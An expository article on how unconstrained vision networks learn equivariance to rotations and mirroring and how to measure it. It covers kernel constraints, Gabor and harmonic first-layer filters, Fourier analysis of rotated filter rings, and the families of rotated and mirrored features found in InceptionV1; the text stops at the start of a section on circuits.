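# Learned equivariance in unconstrained vision networks and how to measure it

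## Equivariance, and what a standard vision network has to learn

A function is equivariant to a transformation, such as a rotation, if transforming its input changes its output in a fixed, corresponding way. This matters in machine vision because shifting, mirroring or rotating a picture usually leaves its content unchanged, so a network that handles one version should handle the others. Engineers can guarantee equivariance by restricting a network's weights. Unconstrained networks, whose architecture does not enforce a given symmetry, often learn to be partly equivariant anyway. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, developed ways to test hidden layers for equivariance. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, found many rotated and mirrored copies of the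 same feature detectors inside a single trained network.

### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

A convolutional layer slides a small grid of learned weights, called a filter or kernel, over an image. At each position it multiplies the weights by the pixel values beneath them and adds the products. The sums form a new grid, called a feature map. A layer has many filters, and each filter's feature map is one channel of the layer's output. This output then passes through an activation function, often ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. Each filter in the next layer spans all of the channels. To shrink the maps, designers add pooling layers, which keep, for instance, the largest value in each small block, or they use a stride of 2, which moves the filter two pixels at a time.

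The vision transformer (ViT), introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. This step is a convolution with a stride equal to the patch size (*Vanilla Group Equivariant Vision Transformer*, 2026). The network adds a learned position embedding to each token so that later layers can use the patch's location. Self-attention layers then mix information between all the tokens, and small fully connected networks process each token separately.

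### Groups, actions and equivariance

A group is a set of transformations that contains every combination and every inverse of its members. Rotations of an image by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees form a group, and so does a horizontal flip together with the identity, which changes nothing. Rotations by at most 15 degrees do not, because two of them can add up to 30 degrees. Translations form a group on an infinite grid, but on a finite image a shift pushes pixels over the edge. Theorists avoid this problem by assuming that the grid is infinite or that pixels leaving on one side re-enter on the other.

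An action is a rule for how each transformation in a group changes a particular kind of object. For example, a quarter-turn rotates an image and its segmentation map but leaves the label "butterfly" unchanged. Applying one transformation and then another must give the same result as applying their combination.

With these terms, a function f is equivariant to a group if

f(g·x) = g·f(x)

for every transformation g in the group and every input x. The dot on the left stands for the action on inputs and the dot on the right for the action on outputs, and Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, stress that the two need not be the same. Invariance is the special case in which the output does not change at all: f(g·x) = f(x). A classifier should be invariant to mirroring, while a segmentation network should return a mirrored map.

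Cohen and Welling argue against making every layer of a classifier invariant, because features that do not encode pose cannot show whether the parts of an object are arranged correctly. In their 2016 experiment on rotated handwritten digits, a network that kept track of orientation until its last layers had an error rate of 2.28%, compared with 3.21% for one that discarded orientation after each layer.

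### What convolution supplies and what it leaves out

Translation equivariance follows from the form of a convolution. The output at position x is the sum over pixels y of f(y)ψ(y − x), where f is now the image and ψ the filter. Shifting the image by t replaces f(y) with f(y − t). If we then rename y − t as y, the summand becomes f(y)ψ(y − (x − t)), so the new output at x is the old output at x − t, and the whole feature map has moved by t. This holds because the weight on a pixel depends only on the pixel's position relative to the filter.

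Shift equivariance breaks down at the image border, where a filter reaches beyond the image and designers usually fill the gap with zeros. In *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, Kayhan and van Gemert (2020) placed the same small picture in the top left or bottom right corner of a black image. A network with one convolutional layer, a single 5×5 filter and a maximum taken over the whole map distinguished the two positions perfectly, which a shift-invariant network could not do. The effect reaches far from the border in deeper networks. The 18-layer ResNet they tested could still classify the location with a border of 128 pixels around the scene. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (2024) also treats zero padding as a source of information about a pixel's location.

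Pooling and stride disrupt shift equivariance more. A convolution with stride 2 is equivalent to an ordinary convolution that then discards every other value, and *Shift-Equivariant Complex-Valued Convolutional Neural Networks* (Gabot, Lim and colleagues, 2025) points out that the discarded positions are the same whether or not the image has moved. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) illustrates the problem with the row (0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1). Keeping the larger value of each successive pair gives (0, 1, 0, 1), but shifting the row by one pixel first gives (1, 1, 1, 1), which is not a shifted version of the first result. Equivariance is now guaranteed only for shifts by a multiple of 2 pixels, and each further halving of the resolution doubles the required multiple. With five halvings, as in the network that Zhang analysed layer by layer, the guarantee covers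 only shifts by multiples of 32 pixels, which was the full width of the images.

The underlying problem is aliasing, in which sampling a signal too coarsely produces false low frequencies. Zhang reduces the error by blurring the maps before shrinking them. Gabot and colleagues describe this as an approximation and use layers that select which values to keep based on the map's content, so the selection moves with the image.

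Convolution does not guarantee equivariance to rotation, even on an infinite grid. Cohen and Welling show that convolving a rotated image with a filter gives the same result as convolving the original image with the inversely rotated filter and then rotating the feature map. The inversely rotated filter generally differs from the original, but if the layer contains it too, its output is available in another channel. A layer with all four 90-degree rotations of each filter is therefore equivariant to those rotations as a whole, even though its individual feature maps need not be. The same applies to reflections. A standard convolutional network can be equivariant to rotations and reflections, but it has to learn the transformed copies of its filters during training.

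Vision transformers have to learn even more during training. Dosovitskiy and colleagues write that all spatial relations between patches have to be "learned from scratch", because the position embeddings initially carry no information about the two-dimensional layout. Even translation is therefore a partly learned symmetry in these networks.

### Two mirrored filters

A minimal example uses a one-row image of three pixels, x = (3, 1, 0), and a filter a = (1, 0, −1), which fits the image in only one position. The filter subtracts the right pixel from the left one, so its output is positive when the row is brighter on the left. Its mirror image, b = (−1, 0, 1), gives a positive output when the row is brighter on the right. The outputs of a and b are (3, −3) before ReLU and (3, 0) after it. For the mirrored row (0, 1, 3), they are (−3, 3) before ReLU and (0, 3) after it.

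| Layer | Output for (3, 1, 0) | Output for (0, 1, 3) | Action of mirroring on the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b, with ReLU | (3, 0) | (0, 3) | the channels swap |
| a alone, with ReLU | 3 | 0 | none exists |
| a alone, without ReLU | 3 | −3 | the sign flips |

The two channels swap for every input, because applying a to a mirrored row computes the same sum as applying b to the original row, with the terms in a different order. On a longer row, the positions within each map also reverse. The row (3, 1, 0, 0) gives the maps (3, 1) for a and (0, 0) for b, and the mirrored row gives (0, 0) for a and (1, 3) for b.

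If we remove b, the layer outputs a single number, and a linear map on a single number is multiplication by some constant c. Mirroring the input changes the output from 3 to 0, so c would have to be 0. But mirroring again changes the output from 0 back to 3, and no constant multiplied by 0 gives 3. A nonlinear map would fail too. The rows (0, 1, 3) and (0, 1, 5) both give 0, but their mirror images give 3 and 5, so the original output isn't enough to predict the mirrored one.

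Without the ReLU, the filter's output on the original image still determines its output on the mirrored image. The filter a is antisymmetric, meaning that mirroring it reverses all its signs, so mirroring the image changes the output from 3 to −3. This doesn't work for a filter that is neither symmetric nor antisymmetric, such as (1, 0, 0), because it outputs the value of the left pixel, and the right pixel's value can't be determined from that.

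### The hidden action

The swap in this example is a hidden action, meaning the way a layer's activations change when the input image is transformed. Researchers know or choose the action on the image and the final output, but nobody has specified it for the layers in between, and in an unconstrained network researchers don't know it beforehand. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, therefore allow each intermediate layer to transform in its own way.

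Both the transformation and the activation function narrow the search. Mirroring an image twice restores it, so if a matrix A describes the hidden action of mirroring, A² must be the identity. For a quarter-turn, A⁴ must be the identity. Bökman and Kahl (2023), in *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries*, show that an invertible linear action that has the same effect before or after ReLU can only permute the channels and rescale them by positive factors. Sign flips are ruled out because ReLU(−z) differs from −ReLU(z), which is why a ReLU layer needs b next to a. Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) explain in *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* that sign flips are allowed with tanh, since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z).

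The same action can also look different in different coordinates. If we replace the two outputs of the example with their sum and difference, the original row gives (3, 3) and the mirrored row gives (3, −3), so the first feature stays the same and the second changes sign. *Flopping for FLOPs* (Bökman, Nordström and Kahl, 2025) uses the fact that, in suitable coordinates, any linear action of mirroring leaves each feature either unchanged or with its sign flipped.

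A network can be equivariant as a whole without having a corresponding action on its hidden neurons. Bökman and Kahl give an example with two inputs and one hidden neuron, which is connected only to the first input and has zero weight to the output. The output is constant and therefore invariant to swapping the inputs, but no action on the hidden neuron accounts for the swap. Shahverdi and colleagues prove that such cases come from neurons that don't affect the output, provided that the network is identifiable. Roughly, this means that two sets of weights computing the same function can differ only by harmless changes such as a reordering of neurons. The active parts of the layers in an equivariant network must then be equivariant under some action. Identifiability has been proved for tanh and several other activation functions, but remains an open question for ReLU. For many networks in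 practical use, the theorem is therefore a good reason to look for hidden actions but doesn't guarantee that they exist.

### Group convolution and the kernel constraint

Cohen and Welling introduced the group convolutional network (GCNN), in which the hidden action is known by construction. An ordinary convolutional layer behaves like a fully connected layer in which detectors at different positions must share their weights, a constraint called weight tying. A GCNN also ties the weights of rotated or mirrored copies of a detector.

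*HexaConv* (Hoogeboom, Peters and colleagues, 2018) describes a computation in which the program first makes transformed copies of each learned filter, then runs an ordinary convolution with the enlarged set. For quarter-turns, one learned filter in the first layer yields four channels. *Rotation Equivariant CNNs for Digital Pathology* (2018) explains that including reflections raises this to eight, and that the channels of every later layer come in groups of the same size. From the second layer on, a filter has separate weights for each orientation channel in the layer below, and turning it by 90 degrees means rotating each grid of weights and moving every grid one place along the cycle of orientations. Training adjusts only the original filter, so the copies stay consistent with it. Quarter-turns and reflections are convenient because they map a square pixel grid exactly onto itself. Other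 angles require interpolation between pixels, which introduces errors that can build up from layer to layer.

For horizontal mirroring, Bökman and Kahl write the condition on a layer's weights as

τ(ψ) = P₁ ψ P₀ᵀ.

Here ψ is the layer's whole set of weights, an array of size c₁ × c₀ × k × k for c₁ output channels, c₀ input channels and filters of k by k pixels. The operation τ mirrors each k × k grid from left to right. P₀ is a permutation matrix that describes how mirroring the image reorders the input channels, and P₁ does the same for the output channels. The superscript T marks the transpose, which for a permutation matrix is its inverse. Because mirroring twice changes nothing, P₀ᵀ equals P₀ here. The equation is the kernel constraint for the flip, and it requires that mirroring all the filters have the same effect as reordering the channels. *General E(2)-Equivariant Steerable CNNs*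 (2019) gives the version for rotations and reflections in general, in which other matrices may replace the permutations.

The two-filter layer satisfies the constraint. Its input has one channel, so P₀ is the number 1, and its output has two channels, which P₁ swaps. Mirroring the filters turns the list (a, b) into (b, a), which is the same result as applying P₁.

An invariant channel is one that the permutation leaves in place. Its feature map still flips left to right with the image; only its position in the list of channels is fixed. A channel that swaps places with another is a permuted channel, called "regular" in the technical literature. If a layer's input and output channels are all invariant, every filter has to be symmetric. If they are all permuted, the filters can have any shape, but each has a mirrored copy elsewhere in the layer, so half of the weights determine the other half.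 Bökman and Kahl's mirror-equivariant version of VGG11, a standard convolutional network, therefore has 4.61 million parameters, compared with 9.23 million in the ordinary version.

Transformers need more changes than convolutional networks to become exactly mirror-equivariant. For a ViT, Bökman and colleagues make half of the patch filters symmetric and half antisymmetric, split the position embeddings to match, and keep the two types of feature separate in every linear layer. A standard ViT has none of these restrictions, and a standard convolutional network isn't designed with mirrored pairs of filters, so any symmetry either shows comes from training.

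### Stating what a measurement assumes

Measuring that symmetry means comparing f(g·x) with g·f(x), so the experimenter has to specify how g acts on the output. In the two-filter example, if the experimenter expects mirroring to leave the hidden layer unchanged, the expected output is (3, 0) but the actual output is (0, 3). The distance between them is about 4.2, which is more than the length of the output vector. If the experimenter expects mirroring to swap the two filter outputs, the error is zero.

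In *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026) passed all 65,536 possible black-and-white images of 4 × 4 pixels through the Sobel-X filter, a common two-dimensional edge detector that is essentially the filter a with some vertical smoothing. Rotating the image by a half-turn rotates the output by a half-turn too and reverses its sign. Their score is 1 when the outputs for the original and rotated images completely determine each other. It was 1 for the half-turn and about 0.2 for the quarter-turns. A measure based on the assumption that the output only rotates with the image would wrongly report a large error for the half-turn, because it doesn't allow for the sign change.

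A measurement of learned equivariance is therefore well defined only if it is stated with the transformation, the layer and the assumed action on the features. The transformation must be described precisely enough to reproduce, since a 90-degree rotation only rearranges pixels while a 30-degree rotation also requires interpolation. The layer matters because a one-pixel shift of the input can shift a convolution's output without changing its values, yet change the values that the next pooling step outputs. The assumed action matters because a layer can have a large error under one action and still be perfectly equivariant under another.

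## Gabor-like and harmonic filters in the first layer

Transformed copies of a filter are easiest to see in the first layer of a convolutional network. The weights there multiply pixel values directly, so each filter can be shown as a small image, usually with grey for zero, white for positive weights and black for negative ones. The weights of a deeper filter multiply the outputs of other filters, so an image of them is hard to interpret without knowing what those filters respond to.

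A well-known example is AlexNet, a variant of which won the 2012 ImageNet image-classification contest. Its first layer has 96 filters of 11 × 11 pixels, each with separate weights for red, green and blue. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* reports that the weights started as small random numbers and that training turned them into coloured blobs and stripes of various widths and orientations. Olah and colleagues point out that many first-layer filters in InceptionV1, another network trained on ImageNet, are alike except for rotation, scale and hue. To show this, they displayed a version of the network with cleaner weights and sorted the filters by their connections to the second layer. A fully connected network also learns copies of the same filter at different positions, which convolution makes unnecessary.

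### Fitting a Gabor function

The striped filters resemble Gabor functions, in which a wave fades out with distance from a centre. In the notation of *LGN-CNN* (2019), slightly simplified, the formula is

h(x, y) = A exp(−x′²/2σ₁² − y′²/2σ₂²) cos(2πf x′ + φ),

where x′ = (x − x₀) cos θ + (y − y₀) sin θ and y′ = −(x − x₀) sin θ + (y − y₀) cos θ.

| Parameter | What it sets |
|---|---|
| A | the strength of the filter |
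| x₀, y₀ | the position of its centre |
| θ | the direction in which the wave runs; the stripes lie at right angles to it |
| f | the frequency of the wave, in cycles per pixel |
| φ | the phase, or where the stripes fall relative to the centre |
| σ₁, σ₂ | how far the filter extends across and along the stripes |

When φ = 0, the filter is even. It has a bright stripe in the middle and a dark stripe on either side, and rotating it by 180° leaves it unchanged. When φ = 90°, the filter is odd. It has a bright side and a dark side, like the filter (1, 0, −1), and rotating it by 180° reverses its signs.

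Fitting means searching for the parameter values that bring h closest to the learned weights, usually by least squares. Bertoni, Montobbio and colleagues (2021), in *Emergence of Lie symmetries in functional architectures learned by CNNs*, did this for 64 filters of 7 × 7 pixels in a network trained on greyscale versions of CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs. They kept the 48 best-fitting filters, whose weights had a mean correlation of 92.61% with the Gabor function. This correlation leaves about 14% of a filter's variance unexplained. Some of the 64 filters had more complicated shapes. For a colour network, the analyst must also reduce the three colour grids to one before fitting, which can erase a pattern that varies only in hue.

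The next step is to tabulate θ, f and φ for all the filters. This needs a convention because different parameter values can describe the same filter. For example, adding 180° to θ and reversing the sign of φ leaves the filter unchanged. Bertoni and colleagues sorted the filters into even and odd ones, and listed the even ones by orientation from 0° to 180° and the odd ones from 0° to 360°. They found the orientations "quite evenly sampled" in both lists.

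How evenly the orientations are spread can also be expressed as a number. For even-symmetric filters, one doubles each angle, plots the results as points on a circle of radius 1 and measures the distance from the centre to the points' average. Four filters at 0°, 45°, 90° and 135° give 0, and four filters with the same orientation give 1. But filters at only 0° and 90° also give 0, although they leave both diagonals uncovered. Multiplying the angles by four instead of two reveals this gap, since the distance is then 1 for the two orientations and still 0 for the four evenly spaced ones. The histogram is therefore worth plotting as well.

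Checking whether two filters are copies of each other also requires comparing their shapes. *LGN-CNN* uses the products σ₁f and σ₂f, which stay the same when a filter is enlarged because its widths grow by the same factor by which its frequency falls. Two filters with the same products and phase but different θ are rotated copies, apart from any difference in size, position or strength.

*Contrastive Topographic Models* (2020) reports Gabor fits for the filters of three statistical models of images, the largest of which had 2.4 times as many filters as the data had dimensions. Models with more filters covered position, frequency and orientation more densely and uniformly, but the distribution of filter shapes stayed the same. A gap in a small filter bank's coverage may therefore only mean that it has too few filters.

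A small fitting error is weaker evidence for a model when the filters are small, because filters with far fewer values are much easier to match. *Why Convolutional Networks Learn Oriented Bandpass Filters* (2020) presents fits of a related model to every layer of AlexNet and two other networks. AlexNet's median error was below 0.04 in the first layer and below 0.02 in the later ones, but its filters shrink over those layers from 11 × 11 pixels (121 values) to 3 × 3 (nine values).

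### From sparse coding to AlexNet

Researchers obtained such filters from photographs long before AlexNet, while trying to explain the primary visual cortex. Many cells there respond to edges or bars of a particular orientation in a small part of the visual field. In 1996, Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, asked whether an efficient description of natural images would lead to the same patterns. They approximated each image patch I by a weighted sum of learned patterns, I ≈ Σ aᵢuᵢ, and minimised

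(squared error of the approximation) + λ Σ S(aᵢ/σ),

where σ is a scaling constant and S is a function such as log(1 + x²). The second term makes it cheaper to use a few large coefficients aᵢ than many moderate ones, and λ sets its importance. The algorithm first finds the best coefficients for a patch and then adjusts the patterns slightly to reduce the remaining error. After about 400,000 presentations of 16 × 16 patches from ten nature photographs, most of the 192 patterns had become small oriented stripes at various positions, orientations and scales.

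Bell and Sejnowski (1997), in *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters*, reached a similar result with a different objective. They used independent component analysis, which looks for filters whose outputs are statistically independent, so that knowing one output gives no information about the others. They applied it to 17,595 patches of 12 × 12 pixels and obtained 144 filters, most of them localised and oriented. Nearly all had high frequencies. When they ran the algorithm on Olshausen's images, which had been filtered differently beforehand, the learned patterns covered several scales. The frequencies in a Gabor table therefore depend partly on how the images were prepared.

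Because these filters are so redundant, Bergstra, Courville and Bengio (2011) learned only one in *The Statistical Inefficiency of Sparse Coding for Images* and generated the others by shifting, rotating and stretching it. Training adjusted only the original filter, which became a Gabor-like edge. On new CIFAR-10 images, the model needed about half as many non-zero coefficients as ordinary sparse coding for the same reconstruction error, and 100 training images were enough to learn the filter. Part of the advantage came from using only 5,000 training images in the main comparison. This was too few for the larger conventional dictionaries, in which many patterns were copies of whole training images. The experiment was also meant to show this difference, since a model that has to learn every version of a filter separately needs more data. The group convolutional networks of 2016 apply the same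 idea of transforming learned filters to every layer.

AlexNet learned the same family of filters, although it was trained to classify objects in photographs and its objective had no term for sparse or independent outputs. Its training data included random horizontal reflections of the images, which favour mirrored pairs of filters, but no rotations, so the filters' range of orientations must have another source.

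### What natural images contribute

An edge is a sum of many waves of different frequencies whose phases line up at the edge. Bell and Sejnowski argue that this alignment makes filters localised and oriented. Correlations between pairs of pixels don't capture it, because they depend only on the strength of each frequency. Principal component analysis uses only these correlations, and its components for natural images are waves that extend over the whole patch. Olshausen and Field obtained identical-looking components from noise with the same frequency strengths as natural images but random phases. The tendency of neighbouring pixels to have similar brightness is therefore not enough to produce Gabor-like filters.

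Olshausen and Field also trained their algorithm on artificial images. It learned single-pixel patterns from images made of a few bright pixels, gratings from images made of a few full-width gratings, and Gabor functions only from images made of Gabor functions. The algorithm was thus recovering the components of its training data, so the stripes it learned from photographs were not built into it.

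Random starting weights don't contain the stripes either. AlexNet's initial weights were drawn independently from a normal distribution, so its filters started out looking like television static. The first layer was also split between two processors, and in every run, regardless of the starting weights, one half learned mostly colourless filters and the other mostly coloured ones. Bell and Sejnowski also obtained qualitatively similar filters from several random starting points.

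These controls explain the shape of the filters better than how many orientations they cover. Photographs contain edges in every direction, so a bank of filters with only one orientation would describe many edges poorly. But some directions are more common than others, and none of these experiments tested whether rotating the training images makes the filters' orientations more evenly distributed. The artificial-image controls used sparse coding, whereas a classifier trained on gratings need not learn gratings if a simpler feature separates its classes.

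### Steering and angular harmonics

A layer doesn't always need a separate filter for every orientation. Freeman and Adelson (1991), in *The design and use of steerable filters*, showed how to make a filter of any orientation from a fixed set of basis filters. The simplest case uses the derivatives of a Gaussian, the circular bell-shaped function g = exp(−(x² + y²)/2). Its horizontal derivative is gₓ = −x g and its vertical derivative is gᵧ = −y g. Rotating gₓ by an angle θ replaces x with x cos θ + y sin θ and leaves g unchanged, because g is circular. The rotated filter is therefore

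cos θ · gₓ + sin θ · gᵧ.

For 30° this is 0.866 gₓ + 0.5 gᵧ. We can check this at one point, (1, 0), where the unrotated filter equals −0.607. A 30° rotation moves that point to (0.866, 0.5), where gₓ is −0.525 and gᵧ is −0.303, and 0.866 × (−0.525) + 0.5 × (−0.303) is again −0.607.

Convolution is linear, so the same weights combine the filters' outputs. If gₓ outputs −1 at some position and gᵧ outputs 2, the 30° filter outputs −0.866 + 1 = 0.134. This works only before the activation function. ReLU turns the two outputs into 0 and 2, and the same weights then give 1.

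How many basis filters a filter needs depends on its angular harmonics. If r is the distance from the centre and α the direction, any filter can be written as a sum of terms

cₙ(r) e^{inα}, n = 0, ±1, ±2, …

The term with index n is the angular harmonic of order n, and it repeats |n| times around the circle. Rotating the filter by θ multiplies this term by e^{−inθ}, which changes its phase but not its magnitude. A filter is strictly harmonic if it contains a single order n, or the pair n and −n if its weights are real.

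The first derivative of a Gaussian contains only the orders 1 and −1 and needs two basis filters. The second derivative contains 0, 2 and −2 and needs three. A circular filter contains only order 0 and needs one. Bertoni and colleagues placed a layer with a single filter, which left no room for rotated copies, in front of their 64 filters. Training made that single filter nearly circular, and its correlation with a circular centre-surround function was 93.67%. A Gabor function contains infinitely many orders, so, as the textbook chapter *Filter Banks* notes, no finite set of Gabor outputs gives the outputs at other orientations exactly. "Gabor-like" and "harmonic" are therefore different descriptions of a filter, although a Gabor function with few stripes can look much like a Gaussian derivative.

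### A ring of rotated copies

Harmonics also describe a family of filters made of N copies of an odd filter, each rotated by 360°/N relative to the one before. We call their outputs at one position a₀, a₁, …, a_{N−1}. If we rotate the image around that position by one step, each copy receives the input that the previous copy received, so the new outputs are a′ₙ = aₙ₋₁, with the last one moving to the front (a′₀ = a_{N−1}). This cyclic shift is the hidden action of the rotation.

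The discrete Fourier transform over the ring is

Aₖ = Σₙ aₙ e^{−2πikn/N}, k = 0, 1, …, N − 1.

Substituting the shifted outputs gives A′ₖ = Σₙ aₙ₋₁ e^{−2πikn/N}. Writing m = n − 1 turns the exponent into −2πik(m + 1)/N, and the part that doesn't depend on m comes out of the sum:

A′ₖ = e^{−2πik/N} Aₖ.

The rotation shifts the outputs of the original ring by one channel, in a cycle. For example, a quarter-turn of the image might change the outputs of four filters from (3, 1, 0, 0) to (0, 3, 1, 0). The rotation doesn't mix the frequencies, and only changes the phase of each frequency k by 360°·k/N.

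| Frequency k | Before the turn | After the turn | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 − i | −1 − 3i | −i |
| 2 | 2 | −2 | −1 |
| 3 | 3 + i | −1 + 3i | i |

The frequency-0 component is the sum of the outputs and is invariant. At the other frequencies, the magnitude |Aₖ| is also invariant, while the phase encodes the orientation. With only two filters, the transform gives the sum and difference already used for the mirrored pair.

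Unlike steering, this works after ReLU, because applying ReLU to every output doesn't change their order. For even filters, which look the same after a half-turn, the copies are 180°/N apart and a full turn of the image goes around the ring twice. A learned ring usually satisfies the equation only approximately, since its spacing may be uneven or a copy may be missing. Olah and colleagues mention an analogous Fourier transform for other groups of transformations. Marchetti and colleagues (2023), in *Harmonics of Learning*, prove that under certain conditions invariance forces a network's weights to take this Fourier form.

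### Filter families in newer networks

In ConvNeXt, a convolutional design from 2022, each block applies one 7 × 7 filter to each channel separately, then mixes the channels at every position. Babaiee and colleagues clustered millions of these filters and found that a few shapes recur across layers, architectures and types of training image. They reduced them to eight "master key filters". *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari, 2025) compares these eight with Gaussians and their derivatives. One is a Gaussian blob, one sharpens the image, two are centred first derivatives along the image axes, and four are finer first derivatives about half a pixel off-centre. Replacing the learned filters with eight idealised ones gave almost the same accuracy on ImageNet.

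Eight filters contain far fewer orientations than AlexNet's 96, but they may suffice because of steering. The channel mixing comes before the activation function, so it could combine a horizontal and a vertical derivative into one at any angle. The two filters would have to receive the same signal from their channels, and we can't tell from the filter shapes alone whether they do. The eight filters also come from all depths of the network. ConvNeXt's actual first layer cuts the image into 4 × 4 patches, much as a vision transformer does with larger ones.

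A transformer often has hundreds of patch filters in its first layer, so *Quick ViTs* (Nordström, 2025) shows their first 16 principal components instead of each filter. Filters from DINOv2, which learns without labels, appear to contain more high-frequency patterns, while those from DeiT III, trained on labelled images, form clearer patterns. Each component mixes many filters, so the components can be used to see which patterns the layer can represent, but not to count rotated copies. Nordström also trained a version that is exactly equivariant to the eight rotations and reflections of a square. Its patch filters have fixed symmetry types. Some change only in sign, if at all, under these transformations, and others form pairs that transform into each other, as gₓ and gᵧ do under a quarter-turn.

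Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues (2026), in *IRIS*, looked past the patch filters and recorded the responses of transformer layers to Gabor patterns at 36 orientations. For each unit they compute

|Σ r(θ) e^{2iθ}| / Σ r(θ),

where r(θ) is the unit's response to orientation θ, shifted so that its lowest value is zero. This is the first frequency of a Fourier transform over the ring of stimuli, divided by frequency 0. It is 0 for a unit that responds equally to all orientations and 1 for a unit that responds to only one.

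The type of training had the largest effect. Mohan and colleagues measured how well a whole layer preserves the circular order of orientations by correlating differences in its responses with differences in stimulus orientation. In DINOv2 and DINOv3, this correlation stayed high until about 60% of the way through the network. It collapsed within the first tenth of AIMv2, which was trained to predict image content in sequence. In a masked autoencoder, which was trained to fill in hidden patches, it was still rising at the last layer. Many units were selective early in training.

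Orientation selectivity alone does not show that a layer's filters are transformed copies of one another, since every unit could prefer the same orientation. Mohan and colleagues test for selectivity by comparing each unit's response curve with versions in which the orientations have been shuffled. A filter with random weights could also pass this test, because its response varies smoothly as a pattern rotates and shuffling destroys that smoothness. Isolating the effect of training requires a comparison with the same network before training.

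### Why a bank of Gabor filters is not enough

Even a perfect ring in the first layer doesn't make a network equivariant. Castro, Pereira and Cardoso explain in *Soft Rotation Equivariant Convolutional Neural Networks* that the next layer also has to be equivariant to the cyclic shift of its input channels.

Suppose the next layer has a single unit that reads only the first channel of the ring. When the outputs are (3, 1, 0, 0), the unit's value is 3, and a quarter-turn changes it to 0. When the outputs are (3, 0, 0, 5), its value is also 3, but a quarter-turn changes the outputs to (5, 3, 0, 0) and the unit's value to 5. The old value doesn't determine the new one, so the first layer's equivariance is lost. A unit with equal weights for all four channels would be invariant, and four units that each read a different channel would preserve the ring. Both arrangements constrain the second layer,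 and pictures of the first-layer filters don't show whether training has satisfied those constraints.

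## Finding rotated and mirrored copies of features in deeper layers

Beyond the first layer, researchers must find out what a channel responds to before they can look for copies of it. The best-known search of this kind covered InceptionV1. A group including Chris Olah and Nick Cammarata, then at OpenAI, published the results in a series of articles in 2020 and 2021. They call each channel a neuron because a convolution applies the same detector at every position, so they count 1,056 neurons in the network's first five layers.

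### The inspection procedure

The search begins with pictures of what excites each neuron. In feature visualisation, a program starts with random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to make one neuron respond more strongly. The resulting patterns do excite the neuron, but they show only the extreme case, so researchers also collect photographs that excite it strongly, moderately and weakly. Photographs can also suggest the wrong feature. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) report that many of the images that most excite one of their curve detectors show clocks. To find out what the neuron was responding to, they multiplied each activation in the layer below by its weight to the neuron and visualised the result, which showed the curves in the images.

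The next step is to group neurons that look like versions of one another. *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) sorts the 1,056 neurons into families, which it calls "ad-hoc, human defined collections". Its authors suspect that some families are real and call others categories of convenience. They wrote whole articles about a few neurons but spent only minutes on many others, so their catalogue is better evidence that certain families exist than of how common they are.

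Rotating the input tests whether the suspected copies respond as expected. The experimenter takes image crops that excite one neuron, rotates them in small steps and records the response of every neuron in the family. The neurons should peak one after another, in the order of their preferred orientations, with peaks of similar height and width. For a mirrored pair, flipping the image should shift the response from one neuron to the other.

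Finally, the researchers compare the weights that lead into each neuron. Under the kernel constraint, if one neuron is a copy of another turned by 90°, its grids of weights should also be turned by 90°, and any inputs that have their own orientations should be rotated to match. They check this by eye for a few channels at a time, whereas later methods match channels automatically.

### The catalogue of families

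Olah and colleagues list several kinds of family in InceptionV1.

| What differs between the copies | Examples |
|---|---|
| Rotation, repeating after 360° | curve detectors |
| Rotation, repeating after 180° | line and edge detectors |
| Rotation, repeating after 90° | hatched-texture detectors |
| Scale | circle detectors |
| Hue | detectors for one colour surrounded by the opposite colour |
| Hue and rotation together | detectors for one colour next to the opposite colour |
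| Mirroring | detectors for dog snouts, S-shaped curves, and a person beside an animal |

The ten curve detectors in the fifth layer are the standard example. They give a list of ten responses at each position in the image, and rotating the image around that position should shift the responses along the list. This can only be approximately true, because a quarter-turn, the smallest rotation that maps the pixel grid onto itself, would have to cycle the detectors in groups of four, and ten is not a multiple of four. If the detectors were evenly spaced at 36°, a quarter-turn would shift each response by two and a half places.

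A family in the fourth layer has a similar problem. Its neurons respond to fine texture on one side and coarse or blurred texture on the other, as at the edge of a sharp object in front of a blurred background. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) reports fifteen of these neurons. A half-turn swaps the two sides, so each neuron should have a partner with the opposite arrangement, but an odd number leaves at least one without a partner. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that some families have such gaps.

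The colour-contrast detectors have a more complicated symmetry. Suppose a detector responds to blue on the left and yellow on the right. Rotating the pattern by 180° swaps the two colours, and so does moving both hues halfway around the colour wheel. A chart of all hues and all orientations would therefore show every detector twice, so Olah and colleagues show 360° of rotation but only 180° of hue.

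Other families fit the definition of equivariance less well. Small circle detectors are mostly in early layers and large ones in later layers, so enlarging an image moves the response from one layer to another instead of rearranging the channels of a single layer. The catalogue also includes pairs of dog-head detectors that differ in snout length, but no simple image transformation lengthens a dog's snout. The features in each of these families are similar and have similar wiring, but there is no group action for which to measure an equivariance error.

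Rotated copies are most common in the early layers, and mirrored pairs become prominent in the middle ones. A plausible reason is that edges and curves occur at every angle in photographs, whereas dogs are usually upright and may face either way. Olah and colleagues estimate that the vast majority of features in the layers before mirrored pairs become prominent vary by rotation, scale, hue or some combination. They judged this by looking through the neurons rather than counting features against a fixed criterion. They also report some equivariance in every network trained on natural images that they had studied by 2020.

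### How the connecting weights produce the copies

A circuit is a group of neurons and the weights that connect them. Olah and colleagues classify circuits by whether their input and output features change when the image is transformed.

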